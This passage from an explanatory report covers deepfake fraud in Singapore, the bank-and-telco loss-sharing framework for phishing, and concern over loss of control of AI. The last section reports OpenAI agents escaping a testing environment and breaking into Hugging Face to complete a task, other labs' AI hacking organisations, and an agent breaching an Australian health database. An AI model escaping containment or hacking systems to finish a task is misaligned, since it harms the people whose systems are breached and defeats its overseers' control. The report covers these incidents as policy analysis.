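Deepfakes also help criminals steal money, for example by imitating an executive to order an urgent transfer. GovTech's *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility* cites data in which 56% of Singaporean businesses reported audio deepfake fraud and 52% reported encountering video deepfakes. The figures don't show how much money the businesses lost or what share of all scams involved a deepfake.

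Since December 2024, Singapore has had a Shared Responsibility Framework for certain phishing scams, in which criminals pose as a real organisation to steal login details and then empty the victim's account. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, created it with IMDA. It assigns the loss in a fixed order:

1. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts about payments, the bank bears the loss.
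2. If the bank did its part but the telecoms company failed in a duty, such as filtering scam text messages, the telecoms company bears it.
3. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

Officials defended the third step as a way to keep customers careful. The objection is that a careful customer can lose everything to a convincing fake, even when both companies followed the rules.

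The framework also leaves out payments that victims authorise themselves. This excludes many deepfake scams, because they persuade victims to send the money willingly. An employee who obeys a fake video of the boss has still authorised the transfer.

The banks' listed duties include offering customers a way to block access to their accounts quickly, the kill switch Tham wrote about. The switch protects customers less if they don't know which payments it stops. By calling for a review of Giro top-ups, Tham treats the $3,000 loss she investigated as at least partly a fault in the payment system's design, and she puts less of the burden on customers' vigilance than the third step does.

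### Loss of control over AI

In 2026 the Straits Times extensively covered the worry that advanced AI systems will act against the wishes of the people who run them. In *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*, Chee (2026) recounted how OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online store of AI software, to complete a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google then said that their AI had also hacked other organisations. In September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a health database there.

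In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, an opinion piece for The Straits Times, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) argued that the law can handle many of the mistakes that agents make, but that harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control". If an agent books the wrong flight, there is a customer who gave an instruction and a company that sold the service, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

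Singapore's government takes the risk seriously enough to seek international rules. In September 2026 it joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on the most advanced models, and it has proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. The government can still regulate lightly at home while seeking international rules, because a small country has limited influence over companies that build their models elsewhere. But its efforts abroad suggest that ministers doubt whether voluntary guidance is enough for the most capable systems.

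Tham's signed articles on the dangers of technology, including those on data breaches, frozen bank accounts and children's screen addiction, deal mainly with present harms. In her breach analysis, she argues for faster patching and automated defence, and her argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems might escape human control.

Whether a person directed the AI matters more for blame than for defence. A criminal who uses AI to steal patient records is to blame, along with any hospital that neglected its security. If an agent steals them without instructions, its developer also bears considerable blame. The hospital needs to fix the same flaws in either case. Teo gave the public a similar reason for putting cyber defence first, saying that because many AI incidents involve cyber threats, Singapore has "no better alternative" than to strengthen its defences.
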